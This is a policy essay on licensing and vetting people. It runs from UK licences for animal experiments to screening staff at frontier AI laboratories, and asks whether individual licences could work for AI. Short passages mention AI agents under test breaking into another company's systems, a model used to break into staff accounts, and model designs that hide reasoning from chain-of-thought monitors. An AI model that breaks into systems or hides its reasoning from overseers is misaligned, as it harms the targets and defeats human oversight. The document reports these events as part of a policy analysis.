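A personal licence does not entitle a student to choose the experiment. When someone applies for a project licence, the Home Office decides separately whether the work justifies the harm to the animals.

An ethics committee at the establishment looks at the plan first. Home Office inspectors then classify how severe each procedure is likely to be and weigh the expected suffering against the benefit to people, animals or the environment. They also check that the plan avoids using animals where another method would work, uses as few as possible, and causes them as little suffering as possible. The Home Office has 40 working days to decide, or 55 for a complex application. It cannot approve experiments on great apes.

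A pointless experiment should therefore fail at the project stage, however skilled the surgeon. A valuable experiment can go ahead even if one member of the team is clumsy, but that person must work under supervision or leave the procedure to a colleague.

The project licence also requires its holder to have studied a relevant science, know the species and be trained in designing animal experiments. The holder doesn't need a personal licence if others carry out the procedures. Steinbruner and colleagues proposed a similar combination of personal and project licences for pathogen research, but no country adopted it.

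### Licences and breaches in 2024

At the end of 2024, 13,311 people held personal licences, according to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*. There were 2,315 active projects at 134 establishments. The Home Office granted 2,164 new personal licences that year, but its report does not include the number of refusals.

The Home Office confirmed 146 breaches of the Act or of licence conditions in 2024, compared with 169 in 2023. In 68 cases, researchers broke the terms of a project licence, for example by taking too much blood. Another 63 involved inadequate care, food or water. Eleven involved wrong or missing personal licence authority. In one, a researcher carried out procedures on 739 mice without the right authority, and in another, a person with no licence carried out a procedure on a mouse.

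Officials responded with 139 pieces of advice, 36 letters of reprimand and two compliance notices, which require the recipient to put something right. Some cases led to more than one of these. Nobody lost a licence as a penalty, and all 11 cases about personal licence authority ended in advice.

### Why the state can enforce it

The Home Office can enforce personal licences partly because the law defines in detail which work needs one. An assistant without a licence may press the button that gives an animal a preset dose of radiation if a licence holder tells her to. During surgery she may cut a stitch, but she may not make or close an incision. Some cases are borderline, but a researcher can usually find out in advance whether she needs a licence.

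The work also takes place at known locations. Inspectors have 134 establishments to cover, plus the farms, rivers and other sites named in particular projects. Breeders and suppliers of the usual laboratory species need licences too, so a scientist who wanted to experiment in secret would have trouble buying animals legally.

An inspector can trace an animal to the person responsible for it from the cage label, which must identify the project, the procedure, the starting date and the licence holder. Researchers must also keep records of their procedures, including whether anyone supervised the work, for at least five years.

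Employers have a strong reason to check licences themselves. An establishment must have a system to prevent unauthorised procedures, and if the Home Office suspends its licence, every procedure there has to stop.

Finally, competence is fairly easy to observe. A supervisor can watch a student inject ten mice and see whether she does it well. If the student fails, she can practise and try again, so a mistaken rejection need not end her career. If a panel wrongly judges someone disloyal, that person has no comparable way to prove the panel wrong.

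Inspectors still see very little of the work. Vet Times' *Animal testing action demanded as report reveals species increases* (2026) reports 2.54 million procedures in Great Britain in 2025, an average of about 19,000 per establishment, or 52 a day. In 2024 the Home Office audited 68 establishments, ten of them without warning, and usually spent one day at each. The inspectorate shrank from 25 staff at the end of 2020 to 13 at the end of 2024.

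The system therefore depends on researchers and establishments to report their own mistakes. They voluntarily reported 101 of the 146 confirmed breaches. Another 36 emerged from reports that project leaders must send when an experiment exceeds its limits, for example because an animal has suffered more than expected. Audits found four, which may mean that few breaches go unreported or that one-day visits are a poor way to detect them.

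### Is the system too lenient?

Animal welfare groups think the penalties are too weak. Animal Free Research UK's *Take Action* says advice was the only sanction in 75% of the 2024 cases, and calculates that at least 542 animals died or had to be put down after breaches. Animal Aid has said that nobody had ever been prosecuted for harming an animal in a laboratory. The Home Office's 2024 figures include no prosecutions, though serious offences can lead to a fine or prison.

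The numbers of animals in these reports are a poor guide to the conduct of individual researchers. Cruelty Free International's *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches* uses the total for 2024, but about 15,600 of those animals were in one building where a faulty boiler let the temperature and humidity drift. The Home Office found that five of them suffered as a result. The total for 2023 was 154,094, and Cruelty Free International traced most of the increase from the year before to a single case.

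The Home Office's list of individual cases is better evidence for the critics. Of the 34 cases that ended in reprimands, 30 are listed only as breaches of the establishment's licence conditions. Researchers who broke the conditions of their personal licences nearly always got advice instead. In one such case, an animal was trapped by its tail for up to 16 hours and had to be put down. An establishment was reprimanded for a similar accident that lasted about 20 hours.

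The Home Office reserves advice for breaches that did little or no avoidable harm, where the facts are agreed, nobody meant to evade the law and a repeat is unlikely. Many of the cases, such as an unauthorised ear clip on one mouse, fit that description, but the case of the trapped animal is harder to call minor. A stronger defence of leniency is that researchers might stop reporting their mistakes if they could lose their licence each time they did. With so few inspectors, the Home Office would then learn of far fewer breaches. This defence does not apply to people who hide their breaches, and the system has few ways of finding them.

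Critics could also object that the Home Office seems to refuse very few applicants. Outsiders cannot check this without figures on refusals, but few refusals would be normal, because applicants need course certificates and people who fail the courses don't get as far as applying. Publishing the courses' failure rates, and how often training officers decline to endorse someone, would show whether the system filters anyone out.

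Outsiders also have limited information about the experiments. The Home Office must publish a plain-language summary of each approved project, without names. Gibson (2026), in *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful*, reported that Cruelty Free International had won a ruling against the secrecy.

### Is it too much of a burden?

Scientists can make the opposite complaint, that the licences take time and money. The annual fee for a personal licence rose from £242 in 2015 to £329 in 2024. At that rate, the 13,311 licences cost about £4.4 million a year, which the Home Office collects from establishments, not researchers. Courses, record-keeping and waiting add to the burden.

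The fee is small compared with a scientist's salary, and the profession is not closed to newcomers, with an intake of 2,164 people in one year, about 16% of all licence holders. Scientists from abroad on short visits can get a decision in five days, and the Home Office may accept their earlier training. These facts don't show how many people the requirement puts off. Economists have estimated such losses by comparing American states with and without a licence, but that comparison can't be made within Britain because the same rule applies throughout.

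Much of the burden comes from the project licence. Two of the breaches in 2024 were using hair-removal cream on 75 mice and restitching one mouse's wound more than 48 hours after surgery, neither of which the project licence allowed. The argument for treating these as breaches of the law is that each extra procedure can cause more pain, and that officials weighed the harm of the experiment based on the plan they approved. A scientist might still reasonably find this excessive. Changing the plan can take up to 40 working days, so a researcher has to foresee such details when she first applies.

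## Who is screened today before working on advanced AI

Governments that check AI researchers mostly check foreigners, to assess where their knowledge might end up. In Britain, for example, a foreign computer scientist may need Foreign Office clearance to get a visa for a university research post. Nobody there needs a personal licence to train an AI model, although scientists need one to experiment on mice. Companies decide for themselves whom to check and how thoroughly.

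### Britain's certificate for foreign researchers

Britain checks foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. The foreign ministry (FCDO) runs the scheme and issues the certificates (FCDO, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*). It does so for "counter proliferation purposes" (FCDO privacy notice, 2020), meaning to stop the spread of weapons.

According to University of Cambridge guidance, a certificate is required in fields where the government thinks a person's knowledge could help a foreign programme to develop weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them, or advanced conventional military technology. The guidance also mentions any activity that may be "against the UK's national interests", a phrase officials could apply to a good deal of AI research.

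The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme already covered postgraduate students when the government extended it to researchers on 21 May 2021. Researchers must apply if they need a work visa for a post that includes research at PhD level or above. Citizens of the European Union, the rest of the European Economic Area, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States are exempt, according to the University of York's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

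Loughborough University's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* states that the university cannot assign researchers the certificate of sponsorship they need for their visa until the FCDO has approved them. This is collective vetting, since no university can hire the person for that post against the FCDO's decision.

The scheme may not cover commercial laboratories, because it binds only employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students. Universities need that licence to fill their courses, but an AI company that teaches no students has little reason to get one. A company without one could therefore hire a researcher whom the FCDO would have checked before similar work at a university.

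Outsiders know very little about the FCDO's decisions. The ministry, then called the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, received 19,300 applications from students in 2017. When a member of parliament asked how many Chinese applicants the FCDO had approved and refused each year, ministers declined to give figures for any single country, citing national security, according to Parallel Parliament. An earlier attempt to get a breakdown of refusals failed when the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over official secrecy, accepted the same argument in ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011) and a tribunal dismissed the appeal. Without such figures, nobody outside government can tell whether the scheme stops many people or treats some nationalities more harshly than the risk justifies.

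Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* reported in January 2026 that officials aim to complete the checks within 28 days but that some scholars had waited up to six months. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, had received so many requests for help that she arranged a debate in parliament. A six-month wait can cause a scholar to lose a job funded by a short research grant, even if officials eventually approve them.

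In 2025, the Dutch government published a draft law on knowledge security screening for consultation. Under the draft, the state would check people before they worked with the most sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes. Commercial AI laboratories were not its main focus.

### June 2026: an offer of help, then a ban

The United States has no equivalent of the British certificate for AI researchers, but in June 2026 its government intervened twice in what foreign staff at AI companies could do.

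On 5 June, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI from theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows officials to share intelligence about threats with the companies, attack their AI systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, improve security at data centres and assist "with personnel vetting".

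Companies can decline this help, and the memorandum sets no standard for staff to meet. The offer could still be very useful to a laboratory, which can call an applicant's former manager but can't search intelligence files for evidence that a foreign official paid for her flights. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to set up the partnerships.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to send two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any other country or to release them to any foreign person, including those in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also stopped its own foreign employees from using them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, gives the most detailed account of how the letter affected staff.

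The part of the June letter that affected employees relied on the "deemed export" rule in American law. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. Weapons manufacturers, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. It usually covers particular designs or data, which an employer can keep in a locked cabinet or a restricted folder. The letter applied it to whole models, which many people in an AI company use every day.

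Nobody checked whether each employee was trustworthy before the ban cut off their access, so it was not vetting. A Canadian who had worked at the company for years lost access, as did someone who had arrived from Beijing the week before.

After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access. Khawam and Schnabel note that the settlement covered only those two models, so the department could impose the same controls on another model or laboratory. They also cite a report by The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. Other AI companies could therefore read the letter as a warning.

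### The arrest at OpenAI

On 13 October, ten days after the deadline for the vetting partnerships, the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, of hiding an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a conference room that executives used. The Indian Express, which carried a Reuters investigation, reports allegations in a court filing that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint reports that searches of his home and devices turned up similar components and photographs of other areas in the building.

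OpenAI dismissed him. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

If they are, they show how little an ordinary background check might have revealed. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade before he joined OpenAI in 2025. He also had a green card. American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban like the one in the June letter would not have applied to him. An examiner who asked about foreign business ties would have learned that he was a part-time partner in a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology.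 But he had not hidden this, and many honest engineers have such ties.

How much any one employee could see may matter more than how he got the job. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's complexity may once have discouraged a thief, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the model weights are not in the shared one. One of the sources said that in August, two months before the arrest, the executive in charge of a new security programme reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security.

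Vetting staff also does not protect against outsiders. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI staff. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository, and they reported this to OpenAI. A hostile government that could do the same would not need a spy on the staff.

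Insiders do steal, though. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of taking thousands of pages of confidential AI material for the benefit of China. His conviction is much stronger evidence than the charge against Alfozan, which prosecutors have not proved.

### What the companies do themselves

AI companies are hiring former counter-intelligence staff. Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article using figures compiled by Reuters, reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counter-intelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by the middle of November. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and about $500,000.

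*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of how AI labs guard against state espionage. Anthropic said it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, and some of its recruits from the intelligence agencies monitor its own staff. OpenAI separates its public and private meeting rooms and has different entry rules for each. Meta keeps its most advanced laboratory in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

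Anthropic also warned investors, before it listed its shares in November, that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would probably continue to do so. Employers can solve this problem with a fairly simple check, confirming each applicant's identity in person, which doesn't require them to predict anything about the applicant's character. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors may put pressure on employees after they join. This is harder to deal with, because the employee was honest when checked.

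A company that vets its own staff is unlikely to vet the person who runs it. In November Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security chiefs, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto". Hibbard's argument about the owners of AI systems also applies to company vetting.

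### Calls for stricter checks

The arrest gave critics of foreign hiring an example. On 3 November, Mint reported that Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, had called the industry a national security threat because federal oversight is weak and companies employ foreign nationals. She argued that a spy could do damage without stealing a model, just by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are.

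That is true, but it makes her case harder to turn into a rule. A laboratory can restrict the few people who handle model weights, but if the secret is which projects the company is pursuing, cleaners, caterers and nearly every employee know some of it.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If officials accepted this, they could hardly let each company decide how carefully to check the people with access to its weights. By contrast, in April, before the arrest, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them.

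None of this had produced a federal vetting requirement for AI staff by early December. The White House accord of September does not cover vetting. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord, and the reproduced text mentions employees only as members of the internal team that checks the controls on models. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that campaigners were still urging Congress to intervene.

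The main proposals in Congress would not screen the people who build AI. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would make companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model for dangerous abilities, and could take 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes no test of the people who build the models. Although the Nvidia affair was about a person, it mostly led lawmakers to demand tighter controls on chip sales. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on national security and frontier model safety, so staff checks could still enter one of those bills. A government task force is also due to report on AI's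 risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it.

### How many researchers are foreign

A rule against foreign staff would seriously affect American laboratories, but the extent is difficult to estimate. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group is wider than the one a ban would exclude, because it includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, and Americans who took a degree abroad. The companies do not publish how many foreign nationals they employ, so the share a ban would exclude could be far below 70%.

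According to MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, more than in any other country and up from 29% five years earlier.

By one estimate, 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions, but the Carnegie Endowment found that about 68% of NeurIPS authors educated in China were working in China by 2025. Both figures can't be right about the same people, so the trackers may be counting different groups. If most of these researchers still come to America, a ban would drive away a large part of the workforce. If most already stay in China, a ban would remove fewer people, but America would also have less talent to spare.

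Whichever figure is right, an excluded researcher can take her skills elsewhere, as Qian Xuesen did. China recruits scientists through programmes such as Qiming, and has also approached leading researchers with no connection to the country.

### Checks that depend on the job

Khawam and Schnabel, who have studied how export controls apply to AI, propose that each laboratory adopt a technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may see controlled technology. They prefer such plans, which defence contractors already use, to either a ban or unrestricted access. The Commerce Department expects the plans to cover management's commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-assessment.

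The laboratory would first work out how much harm someone in a given job could do, then match the check to that harm, as the government does for its own posts.

| What the employee can do | How the laboratory checks her |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no access to the most sensitive systems | Immigration status, and a search of lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks | A review of her substantive contacts with certain foreign countries |
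| Copy the raw model weights, or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a judgement based on the criteria for security clearances, and continuous checks afterwards |

Most employees would need only the check in the first row, which a clerk could complete in minutes. The check in the second row draws on arms export rules, which do not bar anyone for nationality alone. Examiners look for regular travel to the countries concerned, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business and financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass on what she learns. The criteria in the third row include foreign influence, a preference for another country, and money troubles that a foreign government could exploit.

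The laboratory would also record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Logging who opened which file is enough in an ordinary company, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, for example when an employee tests whether it can help design a weapon. The employer may not know in advance what the model will produce.

Some foreign employees would still need a deemed-export licence. Each application covers one person and includes her résumé, and the laboratory must keep her away from the controlled work until the government decides. Citizens of partner countries can see some technology without a licence. Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, and the government's policy is to refuse them access to technical data on the arms list. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep them out of work such as certain weapons tests, but not away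 from the models in general.

Grading the checks greatly reduces the paperwork. Suppose that a laboratory has 900 foreign employees, 30 of whom work with controlled information. If the government controlled access to the model itself, as it did in June, the laboratory would need 900 licences. Under the graded plan, it would need about 30. These numbers are invented, but the most sensitive jobs are bound to involve far fewer people than the whole staff.

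A task force on Security Level 5, the strictest of several proposed levels of protection for AI systems, also recommends graded vetting, monitoring and access control. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, covering personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings.

The middle row of the plan has a weak point, because a review of contacts will flag nearly everyone with family in China. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week and visits them each summer has continuing contact with Chinese citizens and travels there regularly. Suppose 300 people query unreleased models, 100 of them have close relatives in the countries concerned, and a foreign government has recruited one of those 100. The review would flag all 100, including 99 who are innocent. This is still fairer than a ban, because an examiner can then look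 at what each person has done and clear those who are innocent. But in practice it makes nationality the starting point for suspicion again, and the China Initiative showed how easily investigators can mistake ordinary scientific contacts for spying.

The plan could also miss people with ties to friendly countries. The charges against Alfozan involve Saudi Arabia, an American partner, and a laboratory that asked only about ties to its country's main rivals would have missed that connection. The plan also barely addresses American citizens, because export law is about foreigners. An American engineer who sold the weights to pay off a debt would do just as much damage as a foreign one.

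### The Californian obstacle

Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California, where the law makes it hard to investigate employees secretly. An employer that hires an outside firm to report on someone's character or way of life must tell that person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He thinks nobody should show candidates their own counter-intelligence assessments. He has a point when the candidate is a spy, because the assessment would show her what the examiners know and perhaps who told them.

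Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the law. Under the June memorandum, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the information, and give the laboratory only a recommendation about the person's access. Or Congress could override California's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs and leave them in force for everyone else.

Both would make it harder to correct mistakes about an honest applicant. Her right to a copy of the report lets her find out that an investigator has confused her with someone of the same name, or has treated an old university post as current. If the laboratory receives only a recommendation, it can't correct such an error for her.

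The first suggestion could also create collective vetting that nobody voted for. A laboratory could in theory ignore the government's advice, but its lawyers would struggle to explain why it gave the weights to someone officials had warned against. If every laboratory asked the same agency, an applicant would face the same unfavourable recommendation at each one. The June memorandum does not provide for written reasons or a hearing, and like most such documents, it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Officials who help with vetting should at least have to tell a rejected applicant that they advised against her, and let someone with access to the file review the decision.

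### Loyal people can still make dangerous mistakes

Nearly all these checks are about loyalty. The FCDO asks whether a researcher's knowledge might reach a weapons programme, American export officials ask which country it might reach, and corporate investigators look for thieves and impostors. None of them tries to find out whether a researcher understands how an AI system could escape control or would stop an experiment that looked dangerous. Laboratories may well ask about this in job interviews, but each decides for itself.

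The first proposals to vet AI researchers focused on those questions. A test for foreign influence would clear even a very reckless engineer if she was born in the United States and paid her debts.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It was one of the year's most alarming AI incidents, and no spy was involved. Separately, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices complained to Reuters that employees often modified the sandboxes used to test new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Whether or not such a change contributed to the July incident, engineers can alter a sandbox carelessly without being disloyal, and reviewing their foreign contacts would not make them more careful.

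A test of judgement would be much harder to write than a test of loyalty. Export officials can check a passport, but experts disagree about which AI experiments are too dangerous, and a panel might select people who share its opinion. This difficulty may partly explain why governments have started with loyalty, but it does not make loyalty an adequate substitute for judgement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

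In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint gives both sides of the dispute.

All three had worked on supervising AI by reading its chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. People can check these notes for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026 they worried that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher,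 and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in several people, including the three researchers. The security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three at simultaneous meetings.

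OpenAI says its investigation found that the people it dismissed had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for dismissing them. Its research leaders say they agree that companies should keep their models' thinking open to inspection.

The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and that the company never explained in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic precaution throughout Silicon Valley. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman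 said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the messages and the investigators' findings are private. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, since the design of a frontier model is among the things a foreign government would most want, and a company that ignored leaks would deserve the criticism OpenAI received after the October arrest. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a breach, gathered the evidence and judged people who had been pressing it to change its plans. Even if every step was fair, employees who disagree with management can't be sure of that. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations.

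The three lost their access to new designs as well as their salaries. Someone who wants to warn the public that a new design is hard to supervise has to see it first, and only the laboratory can give her access. Outside inspectors also need the laboratory's permission. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, said that OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share from a recent project. Anthropic has promised METR's staff the same kind of access as its own employees, except to information about model designs, which it considers too likely to leak.

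OpenAI's verdict does not bind anyone else, so the three researchers can apply to other laboratories, and METR has since hired Greenblatt. If individual researchers had needed licences, an independent board might have heard their side before they lost their access. But if the board had believed OpenAI, no other laboratory could have hired them.

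## Whether a licence for individuals could be enforced in AI, and whom it would shut out

British officials can enforce a licence for animal experiments partly because researchers usually know when they are about to carry out an experiment. Work on frontier AI is not as clearly defined, and some of it happens outside the laboratories that train the models.

### Who counts as a contributor

People can contribute to a frontier AI system without working for the laboratory that builds it. The system might use a faster training method published by a professor, a free software library improved by a volunteer, and a chip designed by an engineer at another company. A law that required all of these people to hold a licence would cover much of computer science, but one limited to people employed as "AI researchers" would be easy to avoid, because a company could change their job titles.

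The professor's contribution may be the most important of the three. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists outside Germany held back some of their results early in the Second World War, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A single paper reporting the correct measurement might have led them to find their mistake.

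Scholars have had trouble defining even the product that a regulator would license. Carpenter (2024) lists this among the reasons to doubt that the American system for approving medicines would suit frontier AI. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that the meaning of terms such as "dangerous capabilities" is not self-evident and that applying such a definition may sometimes not be technically feasible.

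The best reply is to define contributors by what they have access to. A person would need a licence if they could start or change a training run above a set amount of computing power, or copy the weights of an unreleased model. The professor, the volunteer and the chip designer would not need one, but an engineer who applied the professor's method to a frontier training run would. An inspector could ask the laboratory for a list of people with this access and check it against the register of licences.

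There is apparently no public count of these people. If each of the eight companies that the Center for American Progress names as frontier developers gave such access to 200 to 2,000 people, the total would be 1,600 to 16,000. The per-company figures are guesses, but a regulator could cope with either total. The United States has approved about 8,900 people to handle dangerous pathogens, and 13,311 people in Britain hold personal licences for animal experiments.

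Lawmakers would have to require the licence for copying a model's weights, not for using the model. Laboratories let many employees use a model before its release, so a rule about use would cover much of the staff, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did in June.

Even a narrow rule leaves a gap, because researchers often test an idea on a small model before anyone pays to train a large one. An unlicensed researcher could run all her experiments below the threshold and give the result to a licensed colleague to use in the large run. This hardly matters if the licence is meant to prevent theft of the weights, since she never has access to them. But if it is meant to keep reckless people from shaping the most capable systems, the colleague has to understand the idea well enough to refuse it, and the threshold has to fall as methods improve.

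### Open models and other countries

A licensing board would not know who was running or altering some capable models, because they are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, and anyone can download them, run the models on their own computer and alter them.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares unlicensed AI development to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC licenses broadcasters, but a radio station is cheap to set up, and officials have to drive around with direction-finding equipment to find the illegal ones. One station that the FCC closed in his time was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" for the same reason. He quotes a leaked Google email claiming that training and experimenting with AI no longer took a major research organisation,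 but only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

The email's claim about laptops was too optimistic if it referred to frontier systems, but open models are not far behind closed ones in ordinary conversation. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

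A percentage of these ratings means little by itself, because they work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If one model is rated d points above another, voters should prefer its answers with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The leading model, from Anthropic, had 1,503 points. If the 3.3% refers to these ratings, the gap was about 50 points, so voters would have preferred the best closed model to the best open one about 57% of the time. In August 2024 the figure would have been about 51%. An unlicensed person could therefore already work with an open model that most people would find nearly as good to talk to.

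Conversation is a poor test of the abilities a licence would be meant to control, though. Voters who read two answers can't see which model would do better at a week of research or at breaking into a computer network. The rating gap on a public leaderboard also leaves out laboratories' best models, which they keep to themselves for months. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models by autumn 2026, and reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

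The defence of a licence is therefore that protecting only the newest systems would still delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Once somebody publishes weights of similar capability, the licence for that generation of models serves no purpose, and the board has to concentrate on the next one. Vetting cannot permanently keep a dangerous ability from unlicensed people unless governments also restrict the release of weights, which is a rule about models rather than people.

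Foreign laboratories are a harder problem, because an American licence would not apply to the staff of Chinese companies in China, and someone whom an American board turned down could apply to those companies for a job. Two of them, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic in the same March ratings, so voters would have preferred Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

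National licences can still be worthwhile in other fields. Britain's rules for animal experiments protect mice in Britain even if a laboratory abroad treats its mice badly. In AI, however, an accident abroad could harm people in the country that had vetted its own researchers. A national licence would help against insiders who wanted to steal from a domestic laboratory, since they have to work there, but it would not restrain a reckless team overseas. If the licence slowed the domestic laboratories, that team might overtake them.

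An international licence would need inspections to make sure that no country exempted its own projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains why a worldwide pause would be difficult to verify: training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and whoever secretly continued could gain the lead. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it also gives the company a reason not to stop alone, but the same difficulties would apply to a licence. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a data centre, but they would also have to establish who had used them.

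### When the model writes the code

A licence for individuals assumes that people do the work, which is less and less true at Anthropic. The company reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to the production codebase that the company can attribute to Claude.

Anthropic considers this a cautious figure, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because ordinary software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Its leaders have claimed 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives some outside reason to doubt such claims. It examined an earlier statement by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and concluded that 90% was right for a minority of teams and that the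 company-wide average was probably nearer 50%.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index attempts to measure who decided what to build, which a count of lines of code doesn't show. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find the problem, solve it and put the solution into use with nobody involved.

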